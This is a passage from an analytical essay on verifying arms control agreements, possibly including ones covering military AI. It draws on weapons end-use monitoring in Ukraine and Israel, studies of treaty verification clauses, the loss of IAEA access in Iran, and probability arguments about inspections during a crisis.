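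By May 2024 the overdue share had fallen from 60 to 12 percent, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024). Much of the improvement came from Ukraine's own quarterly reports, which American officials used to update the database and to remove items that Ukraine had fired or lost. Relying on these reports was sensible between partners, but it would defeat the purpose of inspections between rivals, which is to check the inspected state's own account.

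The follow-up also found errors that would cause serious trouble in an arms control dispute. Ukraine had listed 421 items as lost, destroyed or used, and later reported that it still had them. Some serial numbers in Ukraine's reports were missing from the American database, so a random sample from that database could not have included those items. Of the items that had come through other countries, 30 percent had no inventory data.

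US European Command has found no credible evidence that the weapons were diverted or misused, according to the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2026). If a friendly army can lose track of 421 items in its records and later find them, a treaty on launchers or drones needs some tolerance for honest mistakes. A cheating state with 5,000 launchers could use a tolerance of only 1 percent to hide 50 of them.

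### What past treaties did

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it brought together about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students for two days to study what the data might mean for AI. The centre has since published some of the results.

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked at 99 arrangements for verifying compliance in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution provided the inspectors 47 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

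The treaty record is discouraging for two rivals who want to attest each other's weapons remotely, because the remote channels described earlier, such as the test-ban network and the IAEA's reactor monitoring, belong to international bodies. Pairs of rivals have mostly sent inspectors, and have also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites. All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with a state's own surveillance, and all seven bans on concealment, come from two-party treaties.

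Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international organisation for AI, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits as a backup. Anomalies in the monitoring data would trigger some visits automatically, because states are reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful protector. They also worry about recruitment, since leading AI engineers can earn several times an IAEA inspector's salary. This matters less for checking which software a system runs, because a technician can compare two hashes, though someone must first examine the approved model.

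Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, used a wider set of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. The set includes 17 agreements with independent verification from the 1990s, none from the 2000s and two from the 2010s, including New START.

These quick studies count what negotiators wrote down, without measuring whether it worked. The 99 arrangements come from only 33 treaties, so a treaty with many provisions counts several times. An institution may use more remote monitoring because it has more sites to cover, not because the method suits it better. Wan and colleagues may be right to conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time of high mutual vulnerability, but a count of treaties by decade can't show this.

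### Inspection in a crisis

Judging by the record, inspectors are most likely to be absent when a state fears an attack, which is when it most wants to know what software its rival's launchers are running.

The United States stopped monitoring American weapons in Ukraine on 18 February 2022, six days before the full-scale invasion. As of June 2026, security restrictions still kept some State Department monitors away from the front. Noury (2025) reported in *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* that the Pentagon had records for 69 percent of closely monitored items in Israel before the war in Gaza and 44 percent in November 2024. Both countries were receiving American weapons and had little reason to keep the monitors out.

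Iran is the closest example of an inspected rival coming under attack. Inspectors were at the Fordow enrichment plant on 10 June 2025. Israel began bombing three days later, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on the day the attacks began, but a year later it couldn't say how much there was or where it was.

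More attacks followed on 28 February 2026. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would endanger its security. Between the February attacks and early June, the IAEA had access to only one of Iran's declared sites, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

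An honest state would have similar reasons to close its launcher bases. In a crisis it moves its launchers into the countryside to protect them, and an inspector who could ask to see launcher 17 would learn where it was. A refusal in a crisis is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Suppose the verifying state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is cheating. If a cheat would always refuse visits in a crisis and an honest state would refuse nine times in ten, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 22 percent. In calmer times, an honest state might refuse one visit in 20 and a cheat one in two. A refusal would then raise the estimate to about 71 percent.

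Deterrence also weakens when a state expects war, because it cares less about getting caught. If the state would lose four times as much from getting caught as it would gain from cheating, the chance of detection has to be 20 percent to deter it from altering 50 launchers, which takes 23 checks. If it would gain four times as much as it would lose, the chance has to be 80 percent, which takes 158 checks. Inspectors would have to make those 158 checks at a time when they can't enter the site.

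The states could agree in advance what happens when visits stop. Launchers would keep recording, and the owner would have to produce the logs at the next visit. A year of hourly entries takes up less than a megabyte, so even a long interruption need not overwrite earlier entries. Launchers still in depots could keep sending hashes through a one-way channel. COVID-19 showed that a temporary pause can become permanent, so a treaty should also set a date by which visits resume unless both sides agree otherwise.

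None of this would reassure anyone during the crisis, but it would make the gap easier to repair than the one in Iran. If the logs survive and the chips are sound, inspectors can reconstruct what each registered launcher ran. But they could not work out what the owner's factories had built in the meantime, so any new launchers left off the register would be as hard to account for as Iran's missing centrifuges.
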